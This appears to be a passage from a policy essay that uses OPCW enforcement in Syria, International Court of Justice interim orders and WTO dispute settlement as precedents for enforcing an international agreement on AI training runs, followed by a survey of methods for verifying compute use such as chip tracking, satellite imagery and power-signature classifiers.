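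By 2014 there were reports of new gas attacks, and members doubted that Syria's declaration was complete. In April the Director-General set up a team to check the declaration and a Fact-Finding Mission to examine the attacks (dates from OPCW 2023). Because no member had used the formal procedures, both bodies depended on Syria's consent and had no mandate negotiated by the members. The mission could establish whether someone had used chemicals as weapons but could not identify who was responsible. Inspectors acting under Article IX would have investigated whether a state had used them (International Peace Institute 2017).

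The Security Council filled this gap in August 2015 by creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a joint UN and OPCW body, to identify those responsible. Russia voted for it. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and the Islamic State for others. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. Two days later the investigators reported that Syria was responsible for a sarin attack that April on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more extensions in November, and the mandate ended.

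Russia had stopped both the collection of evidence and a response to it. It could do so because the investigators' mandate would expire without a new vote. Their work would have continued if the rules had kept them in office until a majority voted to dismiss them.

The OPCW's own Council also failed to agree that November. Iran and Russia submitted a draft decision that questioned the investigation. Colombia, Estonia, Saudi Arabia and the United States submitted another that blamed Syria, and the members adopted neither.

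### The vote to name attackers

In March 2018 attackers used Novichok, a Soviet-developed nerve agent, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in Salisbury, England. Britain then called for a special session of the Conference and proposed that the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Members defeated five amendments, and Burundi withdrew a rival draft after the vote, according to SIPRI. The adopted decision also lets the Director-General help identify the perpetrators of an attack on a member's territory if that member asks.

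| Date | Body | Decision | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2018 | Conference | The Secretariat will identify those responsible for attacks in Syria | 82–24–26 |
| 9 July 2020 | Council | Syria has 90 days to declare its remaining weapons | 29–3–9 |
| 21 April 2021 | Conference | Syria loses its vote | 87–15–34 |
| 9 July 2026 | Council | Syria regains its vote | Consensus |

The majorities were narrower than they look. If abstentions had counted in the Conference, the 2018 proposal would have had 62 per cent and the 2021 suspension 64 per cent, and both would have failed. The Council's 29 votes in 2020 were one more than it needed. A drafter who wants a council to act against a state with allies should therefore pay as much attention to the treaty's rule on abstentions as to the size of the majority it requires.

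### Did the vote exceed the Convention?

Russia and its allies said that the 2018 decision was in effect an amendment to the Convention, which Russia could have blocked alone because a single vote against an amendment defeats it. The Convention does give the Secretariat the task of finding facts and leaves breaches to the political bodies, and Trapp agrees that the new power goes beyond what disarmament organisations had traditionally done. The other objection was that naming attackers intrudes on the Security Council's role. This has some historical support, because the Council had created the previous body that named attackers.

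The majority's case rests on Article VIII, which allows the Conference to decide any question within the scope of the Convention and requires it to take the measures needed to ensure compliance. The Secretariat must carry out the functions that the Conference delegates to it. Supporters could add that investigations of alleged use were always meant to trace the weapons' origin where possible. The new team would only gather evidence, while the Council and the Conference would still formally decide who was responsible and how to respond. OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) recalls the Security Council's "primary responsibility" for peace, but, as in the argument over aggression, the word "primary" leaves room for other bodies to act. The EU defended the decision on policy grounds, as a crucial step towards upholding the ban on chemical weapons (EEAS's *Statement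 on the adoption of the Decision Addressing the Threat* (2018)).

The majority seems right about the text, because the Convention sets no clear limit on what the Conference may delegate. Russia's stronger argument is that some states never consented to the change. They had joined an organisation whose inspectors did not accuse anyone, and the inspectors were given that power over their objections. The Conference could have sought an advisory opinion from the ICJ but never did. The losing side then tried to use the budget to stop the new team. That November members approved the money by 99 votes to 27, and defeated a Chinese and Russian draft on the organisation's "integrity" by 82 to 30. An AI agreement should state from the start whether its inspectors may name violators, since some members will treat any later grant of that power as illegitimate.

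### From reasonable grounds to a lost vote

The Secretariat's new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020. The team examined three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in two of them and chlorine on a hospital in the third.

The Convention does not define this standard, which the team took from UN commissions of inquiry and similar bodies. It is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and nobody has attached a percentage to it. The ICC uses the same words for arrest warrants, but there the prosecutor must later prove the charge to a much higher standard, with the accused present to answer it. The OPCW has no such later stage. Syria refused to cooperate with the team and had no judge to appeal to.

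Three months after the report, the Executive Council reasoned that if Syria had used these weapons in 2017, then "by direct implication" it had not declared and destroyed them all, HSToday reported. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the attacks, disclose any remaining weapons and correct its original declaration.

Syria did none of this. In April 2021, just over four years after the attacks, the Conference suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation (Asharq Al-Awsat). Syria could still attend meetings, and all its obligations remained. It was the first member to receive this penalty, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the penalty largely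 symbolic. In 2023 the Conference also recommended collective measures, mainly tighter controls on exports to Syria.

The legal ground for the suspension was that Syria had missed a deadline, as Article XII requires. This is clever because it replaces the disputed question of who bombed a town with the simpler one of whether a government has handed over a list. But it protects an innocent state poorly. If Syria had had no weapons left, it could not have declared any, and it would still have lost its vote. The fairness of such a deadline therefore depends on the finding behind it. A finding based on "reasonable grounds" may be enough when the penalty is the loss of a vote that the members can later restore, but it would be a weak basis for cutting off a country's chip supply.

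### What the new government disclosed

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Its successor accepted the mandates of all the OPCW's teams and began opening sites and records to them. Assad's officials had declared 26 sites, but according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, information given to the OPCW suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved.

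In May 2026 the Secretariat announced that it had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Syria amended its declaration in June. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014.

These finds strongly support the Council's 2020 conclusion that Syria had kept part of its programme. They don't alone prove which aircraft attacked Ltamenah, but they make Assad's denials harder to believe. Inspectors rarely get to check their accusations this way, because a new government seldom opens its predecessor's files to them. The finds also show how little the pressure had achieved. Syria kept the bombs despite the 2020 deadline, the suspension and the export controls, and they were found only after a civil war had removed the government that hid them.

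Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its vote only after the Director-General reported that it had completed every measure the Council had demanded. But on 28 November 2025 the Conference allowed the Council to restore Syria's rights after "taking into account any progress made". OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) adds that this decision sets no precedent. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the Secretariat's 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open on 29 June 2026. The Council restored the rights on 9 July 2026, on a proposal by Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored.

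A court applying the 2021 condition would probably have had to keep the suspension. The Council could reward a new government for cooperating, which was sensible, and Syria still had to answer the open questions. But the same freedom would have let the members forgive a government that had only gained new allies. In late November Syria asked for a timetable to end the remaining exceptional measures, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

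### What the Secretariat gained and lost

Naming the attacker gave the members a finding they could act on. In 2017 the Council could not agree on a response to the Joint Investigative Mechanism's findings, but in 2020 it acted within three months of the report by its own organisation's team. The investigators no longer depended on Russia's vote in the UN Security Council, and they can pass evidence to a UN body that prepares criminal cases. The team has accused more than one side, naming the Islamic State in 2024 as the perpetrator of a mustard gas attack.

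The main harm was to the organisation's unity. For its first fifteen years the Executive Council had decided almost everything by consensus. That was slow, but it helped when the United States and Russia were themselves about to miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles. After more than a year of talks, members adopted a decision that let the destruction continue under closer supervision. They did not call the delay a breach in the text, and Trapp reports that they judged it unwise to invoke Article XII. Both countries later finished destroying their stockpiles. The divided membership of 2018 would probably not have handled that case so calmly, though it was also easier than Syria's because both states admitted they were late.

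The inspectors were drawn into the dispute too. After they reported on a suspected chlorine attack in Douma, Syria and Russia challenged their choice of laboratories and witnesses and their conclusions about the gas cylinders, and the Secretariat had to publish a defence of its work. In 2021 an American diplomat told the Security Council that Russia was running a public campaign to discredit the OPCW (United Nations). The power to name attackers does not explain all of this, because the Fact-Finding Mission that investigated Douma did not have it, and an accused state has a reason to discredit inspectors whenever their report can lead to a penalty.

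The OPCW at first reduced the problem by having one team establish that an attack had happened and another identify the attacker. Both teams now work in a single Office of Special Missions. An AI secretariat would have more reason to keep such teams apart, because it would need the same governments to let its inspectors into data centres every month.

It might also need to name violators less often. A bomb can come from either side in a war, but in the invented case everyone knows that the building is in B. The inspectors might not know whether a ministry, a company or a foreign customer ran the machines. If the agreement made each state responsible for every run on its territory, the council could find B in breach without the inspectors having to accuse anyone.

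## International courts, interim orders and trade disputes

The drafters of the nuclear and chemical treaties gave courts a very small role. The usual justification is that courts take years to decide and cannot enforce their rulings, so no government should trust them with its security. The ICJ's record supports this argument for final judgments, but the court can act much faster through provisional measures, which are binding interim orders that protect a party's rights until the court gives judgment.

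### One court at two speeds

Bosnia sued Yugoslavia for genocide at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on 20 March 1993, during the Bosnian war. The court's judgment, *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), came almost fourteen years later, on 26 February. By then the war had been over for eleven years and Serbia had taken Yugoslavia's place in the case. The judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. They ruled that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had failed to prevent it and to cooperate with the UN's tribunal for Yugoslavia. They awarded no compensation.

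The court spent only a small part of those years weighing the evidence. Yugoslavia contested the court's jurisdiction until 1996, brought counterclaims that it later withdrew, and then tried to reopen the ruling on jurisdiction. The final hearings lasted about ten weeks in 2006, and the judges deliberated for nine more months. *Corfu Channel*, the minefield case of the 1940s, took just under two years, which would still be far too slow to stop a training run.

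The court had issued an interim order on 8 April 1993, nineteen days after Bosnia sued, telling Yugoslavia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. The Srebrenica massacre came 27 months later, so a faster court would not have helped. In 2007 the judges held that Serbia had also disobeyed the order.

The ICJ was fastest in the case of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen on death row in Arizona. Arizona had not told him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. According to the ICJ's *LaGrand Case* (1999), Germany sued the United States at 7.30 p.m. on 2 March 1999, about 27 hours before the execution. The court's acting president met both sides at nine the next morning. The American representative objected to an order without a hearing, but the judges unanimously issued the order that day, using a power they had never used before. UN News' *World Court finds US breached obligations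 to Germany in LaGrand brothers case* (2001) reported that Arizona executed LaGrand the same day.

Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion. Russia did not attend the hearing on 7 March but sent a letter, which the judges took into account. On 16 March, eighteen days after Ukraine filed, they ordered Russia by thirteen votes to two to suspend its military operations immediately (ICJ, *The Court indicates provisional measures*, 2022). The Kremlin rejected the order the next day.

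The Gambia, which sued Myanmar over the Rohingya in November 2019, waited about ten weeks for its order. Even Ukraine's eighteen-day wait would have been longer than B's two-week run, so an AI agreement would need a deadline closer to the time the court took in LaGrand.

### What A would have to show

In the order on Ukraine's request, the ICJ's *Allegations of Genocide* (2022), the judges set out the conditions for provisional measures:

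- The treaty clause that the applicant relies on must appear, at first sight, to give the court jurisdiction.
- The right that the applicant wants to protect must be plausible, and the measures must be linked to it.
- There must be a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to that right before the final judgment.

None of these requires proof of a breach. The judges made no definitive findings of fact, and Russia remained free to contest everything later.

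If the AI agreement gave the court jurisdiction, A could probably meet the conditions on jurisdiction and harm. Once B had trained a model, it could copy the parameters to other machines within hours, and nobody could later be sure that every copy had been deleted. A could ask the court to order B to halt the computation and keep its operating logs. The court has protected evidence before, when it ordered Myanmar to preserve anything related to the alleged genocide.

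Plausibility would be harder to show. The judges mainly ask whether the right could exist in law, but they have sometimes required evidence too. In 2017, in an earlier case between Ukraine and Russia, they refused to order measures on terrorism financing because Ukraine had not offered enough evidence that the people sending the money knew or intended how it would be used. B would argue that a large electricity bill is also too little evidence of what its machines are doing. I think A would need at least some sign of AI training, such as an engineer's account, to be confident of an order.

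An interim order can also protect a right that turns out not to exist under the treaty. No treaty allowed Ukraine to sue Russia over the invasion itself, so Ukraine relied on the Genocide Convention and argued that Russia had invaded on a false accusation of genocide. In February 2024 the judges decided that they had no jurisdiction over the claims about the invasion and kept only the question of whether Ukraine had committed genocide. Russia lost nothing because it had ignored the interim order to stop fighting, but a state that obeyed would have suspended its campaign for nearly two years over a dispute the court could not decide. A specific clause in the AI agreement would make such a mistake less likely.

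### How often states obey

For decades governments disagreed over whether interim orders were binding. In its *LaGrand Case* judgment of June 2001, the International Court of Justice ruled for the first time that they were. It also found, by thirteen votes to two, that the United States had breached the order on LaGrand.

Since then states have complied with the substance of about half of the court's interim orders, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026). *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* gives the same figure and adds that the rate is falling. States have complied with final judgments much more often, partly because many of those judgments concern borders or waters that both governments wanted the court to divide.

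Compliance averages one half but varies widely between cases. Pakistan did not execute Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian it had sentenced to death as a spy, after the court told it in 2017 to wait for the judgment. Russia, Israel and Myanmar have not complied with orders about wars that their governments considered vital. A government that saw its training run as a race for survival would probably not comply either, but one that was only testing the limits of the agreement might comply, as Pakistan did.

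States comply more reliably with orders to report. According to Völkerrechtsblog, every state the court has ordered to report on its compliance has done so. Under a rule in force since 2 February 2026, the court publishes these reports unless a party objects and the judges agree to withhold them. In January 2026 it had already released twelve reports by Myanmar, totalling almost 1,600 pages. An order requiring B to report weekly on its use of the chips would therefore have a fair chance of producing some reports, though B would be describing its own conduct.

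The International Court of Justice can't enforce its interim orders. It notifies the Security Council of each one, but any permanent member can veto action there. The parties to an AI agreement could agree on consequences in advance. For example, if a state ignored an interim order, the others could be required to stop shipping chips to it until it complied. They would not need a Council vote, but their customs officers would have to enforce the ban.

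### The standard for grave charges

In the Bosnian case, the judges required "fully conclusive" evidence for the charge that Serbia had committed genocide or controlled those who did. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, they required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". Neither phrase corresponds to a percentage, but the second standard is evidently lower. The judges cleared Serbia of the first charge and ruled against it on the second.

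The drafters of an AI agreement could use the same division. A charge that B's government ordered a forbidden run might need nearly conclusive proof, since it accuses the state of bad faith. A charge that B failed to declare a large data centre or to supervise the company inside could succeed on weaker evidence. The drafters could also write these standards of proof into the agreement, so that judges would not have to decide how grave a training run is. However, states might then bring only the lesser charges, and a government that had deliberately cheated would be found only careless.

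### Corfu Channel and the hidden data centre

The distinction between grave and lesser charges goes back to *The Corfu Channel Case* (ICJ, 1949). Britain accused Albania of conspiring with Yugoslavia to lay the mines that had damaged British ships, relying partly on hearsay from a former Yugoslav naval officer. According to the ICJ's own summary, the judges held that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required more certainty than this evidence provided.

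Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. On this point the judges accepted circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait and had insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass. Naval experts whom the court sent to the coast concluded that lookouts posted there would have noticed anyone laying mines. By eleven votes to five, the judges found that Albania had known about the mines and had broken its duty to warn approaching ships.

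B controls its territory as Albania did, so A could build its case about a hidden data centre from chip purchase records, satellite images of the cooling plant and the power drawn from the dam. A would still carry the burden of proof, and there would be room for reasonable doubt as long as B's weather models could explain the same facts.

The cases also differ in a way that hurts A. In *Corfu Channel*, the mines had blown up two ships, so nobody could deny that they existed, and the judges had to infer only what Albania knew. In A's case, the forbidden act is in doubt. The precedent would help A much more if the model had already surfaced, perhaps through a leak, and B claimed that a private company had trained it without the government's knowledge. Judges could then reasonably infer that the government knew, because the training would have used as much electricity as a town.

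Britain had collected some of its evidence by sweeping the strait for mines in November 1946, against Albania's wishes. The judges declared that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty, but they did not exclude the mines it found from evidence. A could expect similar treatment if its spies copied files from B's servers. The court might rule in A's favour and also declare that A had broken the law.

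### Nicaragua and the Security Council's role

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and arming the Contras, rebels who were trying to overthrow its government. The United States argued that the court should not hear the case, because the UN Charter leaves ongoing armed conflicts to the political organs, above all the Security Council, and because judges cannot establish facts while the fighting is still changing them.

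The judges rejected both arguments in November 1984. They held that the Council's "primary" responsibility for peace was not exclusive. Both bodies can deal with the same events because the Council has political functions and the court has legal ones. If the facts were too uncertain, Nicaragua would fail to prove its case. This reasoning would apply more strongly to an AI agreement, since a dispute over a training run need not involve fighting.

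The United States then withdrew from the proceedings. The judges still had to satisfy themselves that Nicaragua's claims were well founded, and they relied heavily on American officials' public statements. In June 1986 they held the United States responsible for the mining and for its support of the rebels. They did not hold it responsible for the rebels' atrocities, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States controlled those operations. This distinction makes it unlikely that the judges only wanted to condemn an absent superpower.

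The judgment did little for Nicaragua. Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras that year. The United States vetoed Security Council resolutions calling for compliance. The General Assembly voted 94 to 3 for a resolution calling for compliance, but it was not binding. In 1991, a new Nicaraguan government that wanted good relations with Washington dropped the country's claim for compensation.

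The case is strong evidence that a court cannot stop a superpower that has decided to continue. But the court did at least produce a reasoned finding, and a political body would not necessarily have done better, since the veto would have protected the United States there from the start.

Three days before Nicaragua filed its case, the United States announced that, with immediate effect, its consent to the court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states. The judges held it to the six months' notice it had promised in 1946. An AI agreement would need a similar notice period, so that a state could not leave the court's jurisdiction on the day it started a forbidden training run.

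### Evidence that a government will not show

When the United States left the Nicaragua case, it explained that much of its evidence came from sensitive intelligence, which it would not present in public or to a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. State A would face the same problem. If it showed the judges a message intercepted from State B's data centre, B would learn which line was being intercepted and could stop using it.

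The ICJ has no developed procedure for handling secret evidence. It can ask a party for documents and formally note a refusal, but it can't compel disclosure. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld naval orders as secret, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal. In the Bosnian case, Serbia had given the UN's tribunal for Yugoslavia the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council on condition that parts of them stay secret. Bosnia asked the ICJ to demand the full text. The judges declined, mainly because Bosnia had so much other material from that tribunal, and nobody can say whether the hidden passages would have changed the result. The court's vice-president criticised the decision in his dissent.

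The International Criminal Court's prosecutor may accept confidential documents on condition that they are used only to find other evidence. For the court's first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the prosecutor collected many documents this way, mostly from the UN. Some of them might have helped the defence, but Lubanga could not see them, so the judges halted the case in June 2008. It resumed only after the UN agreed to disclosure, and the trial opened in January 2009.

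In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled on the use of secret evidence in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets European governments had frozen because a Security Council committee had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. The court held that an authority may keep sensitive material from the person concerned if it shows the material to the court and justifies the secrecy. If the authority refuses to show the material even to the court, the judges will decide the case using only the remaining evidence. The EU lost because that evidence did not support the accusations against Kadi.

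Showing secrets to the judges alone works best when all sides trust them, and A would have little reason to trust a tribunal that included a judge from B. A would probably do better to use its intelligence to tell inspectors where to look. B could then see and answer the evidence they found, and A's source would stay out of the case. This fails if B refuses to let the inspectors in, unless judges may hold the refusal against B, as the IAEA Board did with North Korea. In 1999 the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) also accepted that a panel may draw adverse inferences when a government withholds information.

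### How the WTO turned a vote into a formality

Trade disputes at the WTO go through both judges and a political body. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a panel of three people who take no instructions from any government examines the complaint and writes a report. The report takes effect when it is adopted by the Dispute Settlement Body, which is made up of all member states.

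Before 1995 the losing state could block the adoption of a report by objecting. Now the members adopt a report unless all those present, including the state that won the case, agree to reject it, and they have never rejected one. A similar rule applies to creating a panel, which the accused state can delay only once. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on new American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again at the next meeting, the United States cannot block the panel alone.

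| Stage | Normal limit | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Talks before a state can request a panel | 60 days | 20 days |
| Panel's work | 6 months | 3 months |
| Appeal | 60 days, 90 at most | No fixed limit, but "every effort" to speed up |
| Time for the loser to comply | Up to 15 months as a guideline | No separate limit |

WTO panels have regularly missed their deadlines. By 2015 they took about 14 months, according to the WTO's *Resolving disputes* (2015), which still calls the system one of the world's fastest. *Busier than ever* (2018) attributes the later delays to more complex cases and a staff shortage, and says that parties appealed an average of 68 per cent of panel reports.

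If the loser still does not comply, the winner may raise tariffs against it, up to the value of the harm. The winner normally gets nothing for losses before that point, so a government can break the rules for several years and then stop without paying compensation. An AI agreement with this gap would let B finish its training run and keep the model. The agreement's remedies would have to apply to the model itself, for example by requiring B to delete it or keep it out of use.

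The WTO has also had trouble with its security exception, which lets a state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests in wartime or another international emergency. In 2019 a panel ruled that judges may examine whether such an emergency exists, and then accepted Russia's defence of its limits on Ukrainian goods in transit. The United States maintains that each state decides this for itself. When China complained in December 2022 about American export controls on advanced chips, the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. An AI agreement with a similar exception would hardly bind anybody, because every party could describe its largest training runs as a matter of security.

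### Appeals into the void

The WTO's drafters removed the losing party's power to veto dispute reports, but they let any member veto appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law. The body is meant to have seven judges, three of whom hear each case, and WTO members appoint them by consensus. The United States blocked every appointment from 2017, and by 11 December 2019 too few judges were left to take a new case. All seven seats are now vacant.

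A state that loses before a World Trade Organization panel can appeal, and the members may not adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. But the Appellate Body has nobody to hear it. In September 2020, a panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States appealed the next month and kept the tariffs. Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States also appealed a ruling against its clean-energy tax credits in February 2026, at the same meeting where it blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time.

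By 24 November 2026 the United States had blocked the proposal to fill the seats 102 times, most recently when Colombia presented it on behalf of 132 members. US representatives argue that the appeal judges created rights and obligations that governments had never accepted, and they have listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some trade lawyers share part of this criticism. But the United States could have sought changes to the rules without disabling appeals for everyone else.

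WTO members still use the dispute system and have brought 55 new cases since the paralysis began, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). In 2020, a group that includes China, Brazil and the EU set up a substitute under which arbitrators hear appeals between its members. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* counts 61 members and two completed appeals. The United States has not joined. The news item also mentions eight disputes that the parties settled themselves within two years, so states still find the procedure useful for bargaining. However, most of the states that have chosen to stay bound are not the ones whose compliance is in doubt.

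Russia ended the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria in much the same way, by vetoing a renewal. The parties to an AI agreement could guard against this by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive, or by having a neutral official fill any seat that stays empty for a month. They could also make a panel's report final if no appeal judges are available. At a session on 27 October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final, but any change to the rules would need the agreement of the United States.

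## Monitoring training runs and what it can prove

A fast court would be of little use to state A without evidence. A would have to show that the building near the dam holds AI chips, that those chips trained a model of the kind the agreement covers, and that the training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A satellite image helps with the first point but not the third. Most methods that measure computation directly need equipment inside the building, which B never declared.

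Many of the methods for monitoring training runs go back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, and that developers should keep enough records for inspectors to check how they trained the model. Governments would also track chips, so that nobody could collect enough untracked ones for a large run.

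### Two surveys of the methods

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (MIRI, November 2024), Scher and Thiergart asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They assumed that a violator might spend billions of dollars on deception, and wanted monitoring to make a violation many times more expensive. They concluded that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, but only with strong political will. Most of the technical methods still needed years of research, so inspectors with physical access would have to make up for their absence.

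*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and AI policy. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and has not had formal peer review. The paper splits verification into four checks. Monitors must confirm that a state's declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that declared machines did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared machines. A violator will look for the weakest check, so the system is only about as strong as that one.

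They then describe six layers of monitoring, each of which could in principle cover all four checks:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. devices that tap the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure signals such as power use, combined with re-running some of the declared work
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

The RAND survey covers work on the scale of thousands of chips running for several months. B's run would qualify, since 20,000 chips can do about as much computing in two weeks as 3,000 chips can in three months. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in such monitoring. For now, the researchers expect that a determined state could get around the first three layers. They think the three layers that rely on people could start soonest.

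The table applies the surveys and some later tests to B's case.

| Method | What it could show | When | Readiness | Who could see the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and transfer records | B acquired the chips | Before the run | Workable for new chips, patchy for old ones | Judges and B, with prices removed |
| Satellite images | A building with the size and cooling of a data centre | During construction | In use | Anyone, if the images are commercial |
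| Electricity records | A heavy, steady load | Within weeks | Needs the power company's help | Judges and B |
| Declarations | What B says it ran | On the treaty's schedule | Ready | Inspectors |
| Power sensors | Training rather than other work | Within seconds | Laboratory tests | Preferably only the result |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | Soon after the work | Research | Only the result |
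| On-chip records | The code and data used | Soon after the work | Years away for a rival state's chips | A signed certificate |
| Re-running work | Whether declared work took place as described | After the work | Research | Only the result |
| Inspectors | Chips, cables and logs | Days after B admits them | Ready | Judges and B |
| Staff | What the run was for and who ordered it | Unpredictable | Ready | Judges, with protection for the witness |
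| Intelligence | Potentially any of these | Unpredictable | In use | Often nobody outside A's government |

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. A registry could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, where inspectors would check a random sample.

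Chips already sold are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. B needs only 20,000 for the training, so a registry that showed no violation would not prove that B had complied. A record that B had received that many chips would show that it could have done the training, but not that it did.

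Chips could also report where they are. A chip would use a secret key to prove its identity to several servers, which would time its answers. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within two milliseconds of a server's request must be within 300 kilometres of that server. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a version secure against a rival state was at least two years away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still lists this among the methods that nobody uses to check export controls. It also recommends a follow-up investigation of any suspected violation, which is sensible because a chip that fails to answer may just be broken or switched off.

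Satellites are most useful for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips is mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. An automatic classifier they cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin, and intelligence agencies may do better.

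B's 20,000 chips would draw roughly 20 megawatts, so a satellite would probably detect the building. But by one estimate the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and some cryptocurrency mines and factories also draw that much power steadily. If B had disguised the site, A might not have found it, since Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A satellite image is therefore a good reason to request an inspection, but it is a poor basis for ruling that B broke the agreement.

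### Reading a chip's power use

During training, a chip repeatedly processes a batch of data and then updates the model's parameters. The updates leave a recognisable pattern in the chip's electric current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

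*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the readings that chips produce about themselves, with a data set built from more than 1,400 labelled records. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that this method reached 98 per cent across nine types of chip. These readings need no extra hardware, but B's operators could falsify them, so an external sensor would give A better evidence.

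Kimpson instead recorded a chip doing permitted work and taught a monitor to flag anything that looked different, so the monitor needed no examples of forbidden training. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the training samples. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These results are encouraging, but the experiments were small. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of B's. Both earlier classifiers did much worse against some disguises they had not been trained on, although a second test by Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the lost performance. Kimpson's monitor can also miss training if the original recording of permitted work is corrupt. Inspectors can check for this fault by testing the monitor on known training, but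 that does not expose every case.

A judge cannot be 97 per cent sure of a flag just because the classifier is 97 per cent accurate, since most flags can be false when forbidden training is rare. Suppose the classifier is equally accurate on training and on other work, and that one sample in a thousand comes from a forbidden training run. Of 100,000 samples, it would correctly flag 97 of the 100 forbidden ones and wrongly flag about 3,000 others, so a flagged sample would have only a 3 per cent chance of being forbidden training. Kimpson's single false alarm is not enough to establish a rate, but if false alarms were as frequent across 20,000 chips, there would be about 2,300 an hour.

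A would have to base its case on the pattern of alarms across the whole building. A real training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips for days, while random false alarms would be scattered. But thousands of chips might also raise the same false alarm if B installed a permitted program that was new to the monitor.

Power measurements can also reveal secrets. Rahman and Tajdari mention a 2022 experiment in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. So B would have good reason to keep the raw data inside the building and let the sensors send out only a short result.

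### Data between chips

Chips that train one model together must exchange large amounts of data, and taps on the cables could record a random sample of it. Baker and colleagues think taps could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chip. Taps are also of little use if B encrypts the data and keeps the key.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from data, and almost any change to the data changes the code. In a dispute, these codes could show whether the records B hands over are the originals. The method does not need a processor that both states trust, which is one of the hardest things for rivals to agree on.

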